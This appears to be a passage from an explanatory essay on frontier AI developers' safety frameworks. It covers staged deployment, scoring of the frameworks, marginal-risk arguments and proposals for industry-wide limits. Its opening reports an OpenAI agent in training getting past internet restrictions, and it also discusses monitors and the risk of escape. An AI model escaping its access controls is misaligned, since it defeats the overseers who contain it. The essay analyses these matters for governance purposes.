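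The stages resemble the limited trial in the warehouse, where one vehicle in ten ran first, except that here the first stage can itself cause harm outside the company. The agent that got past OpenAI's internet restrictions in September was still in training. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the halt in training and evaluation that followed lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. A fast stop limits the damage once someone has noticed a problem, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to notice it. OpenAI's target in August was to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

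Neither document sets an acceptable level of risk, so a reviewer can check whether the records are tamper-proof and whether the monitor works, but not whether the remaining chance of an escape is below a limit. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan, safety researchers at the University of York, discuss more broadly how to build such cases, drawing on the long use of safety cases in older safety-critical industries.

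### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses twelve developers' frameworks against the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, all then at SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria for identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk, and supported each score with quotations and reasons.

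| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Highest overall score | 34% (Anthropic) |
| Median overall score | 18% |
| Lowest overall score | 8% (Cohere) |
| Score of a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion | 54% |
| Highest score on defining a risk tolerance | Below 25% |

A risk tolerance here means the greatest risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Every company did poorly on it, usually because it defined its thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it or notice when it rises.

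The scores cover only what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers scored whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. The scoring involves judgement, and the ideal came from an earlier paper whose lead author also worked on this one. A different group might have weighted governance or security more heavily. The result on risk tolerance would be harder to dispute, since all twelve companies fell short on a point that anyone can check by looking for a number. Anthropic's score predates its change of policy, so it doesn't describe the current framework.

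The vagueness has legal consequences. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the framework that the developer itself published. A promise to pause above a stated level of risk is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing, so the law gives companies a reason to remove the stated level.

### Marginal risk

A developer can also argue that its model adds little to a danger that already exists. This added danger is called the marginal risk, and it is the right quantity for judging what a single decision changes. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding a new one protects nobody from misuse and deprives honest users of something useful.

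All three developers allow for this reasoning. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the risk is "net new". According to The Decoder, OpenAI also reserves the option to adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic defines marginal analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

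The argument depends mostly on the word "unavoidably". Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and that releasing either or both would raise the yearly chance of a deadly epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Each company expects the other to release, so each calculates that its own release adds no risk. Both release, the chance rises by 1.2 percentage points, and neither accepts responsibility for the increase. Each calculation was correct if the other company was going to release anyway, and that assumption came true because both companies made it.

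Timing weakens the argument further. If a rival will release an equivalent model in six months, releasing now adds half a year of the extra risk, or about 0.6 percentage points in this example. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that the leading American companies are a few months apart and six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A few months can be long enough to screen more DNA orders or repair vulnerable software, so waiting may be worthwhile even if the rival is certain to release its model.

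Total risk can also grow in small steps. If each new model raises the danger by 10% compared with the models already available, ten releases multiply it by about 2.6. No single release looks alarming, because each is compared with a baseline that includes the earlier ones. The French railway rule avoids this problem where a new train replaces one that is at least as dangerous. A new AI model is usually added to those already available, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in the same way.

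A fixed baseline prevents the drift, and Anthropic partly uses one. Its threshold for novel biological weapons depends on whether a team could do with the model what would otherwise require a rare specialist. Anthropic gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so models released since then don't make the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic can still base its decision to go ahead on a moving baseline, but it must then acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, explain how competitors' models affected its reasoning, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

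These conditions make the argument more visible, but only a rule that also binds competitors could remove the incentive behind it. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own September pause as a reason for common standards, as reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block training, internal use or release when they judge the risk unacceptable. Regulators would have to define "unacceptable", and an American law would not bind a Chinese developer six months behind.
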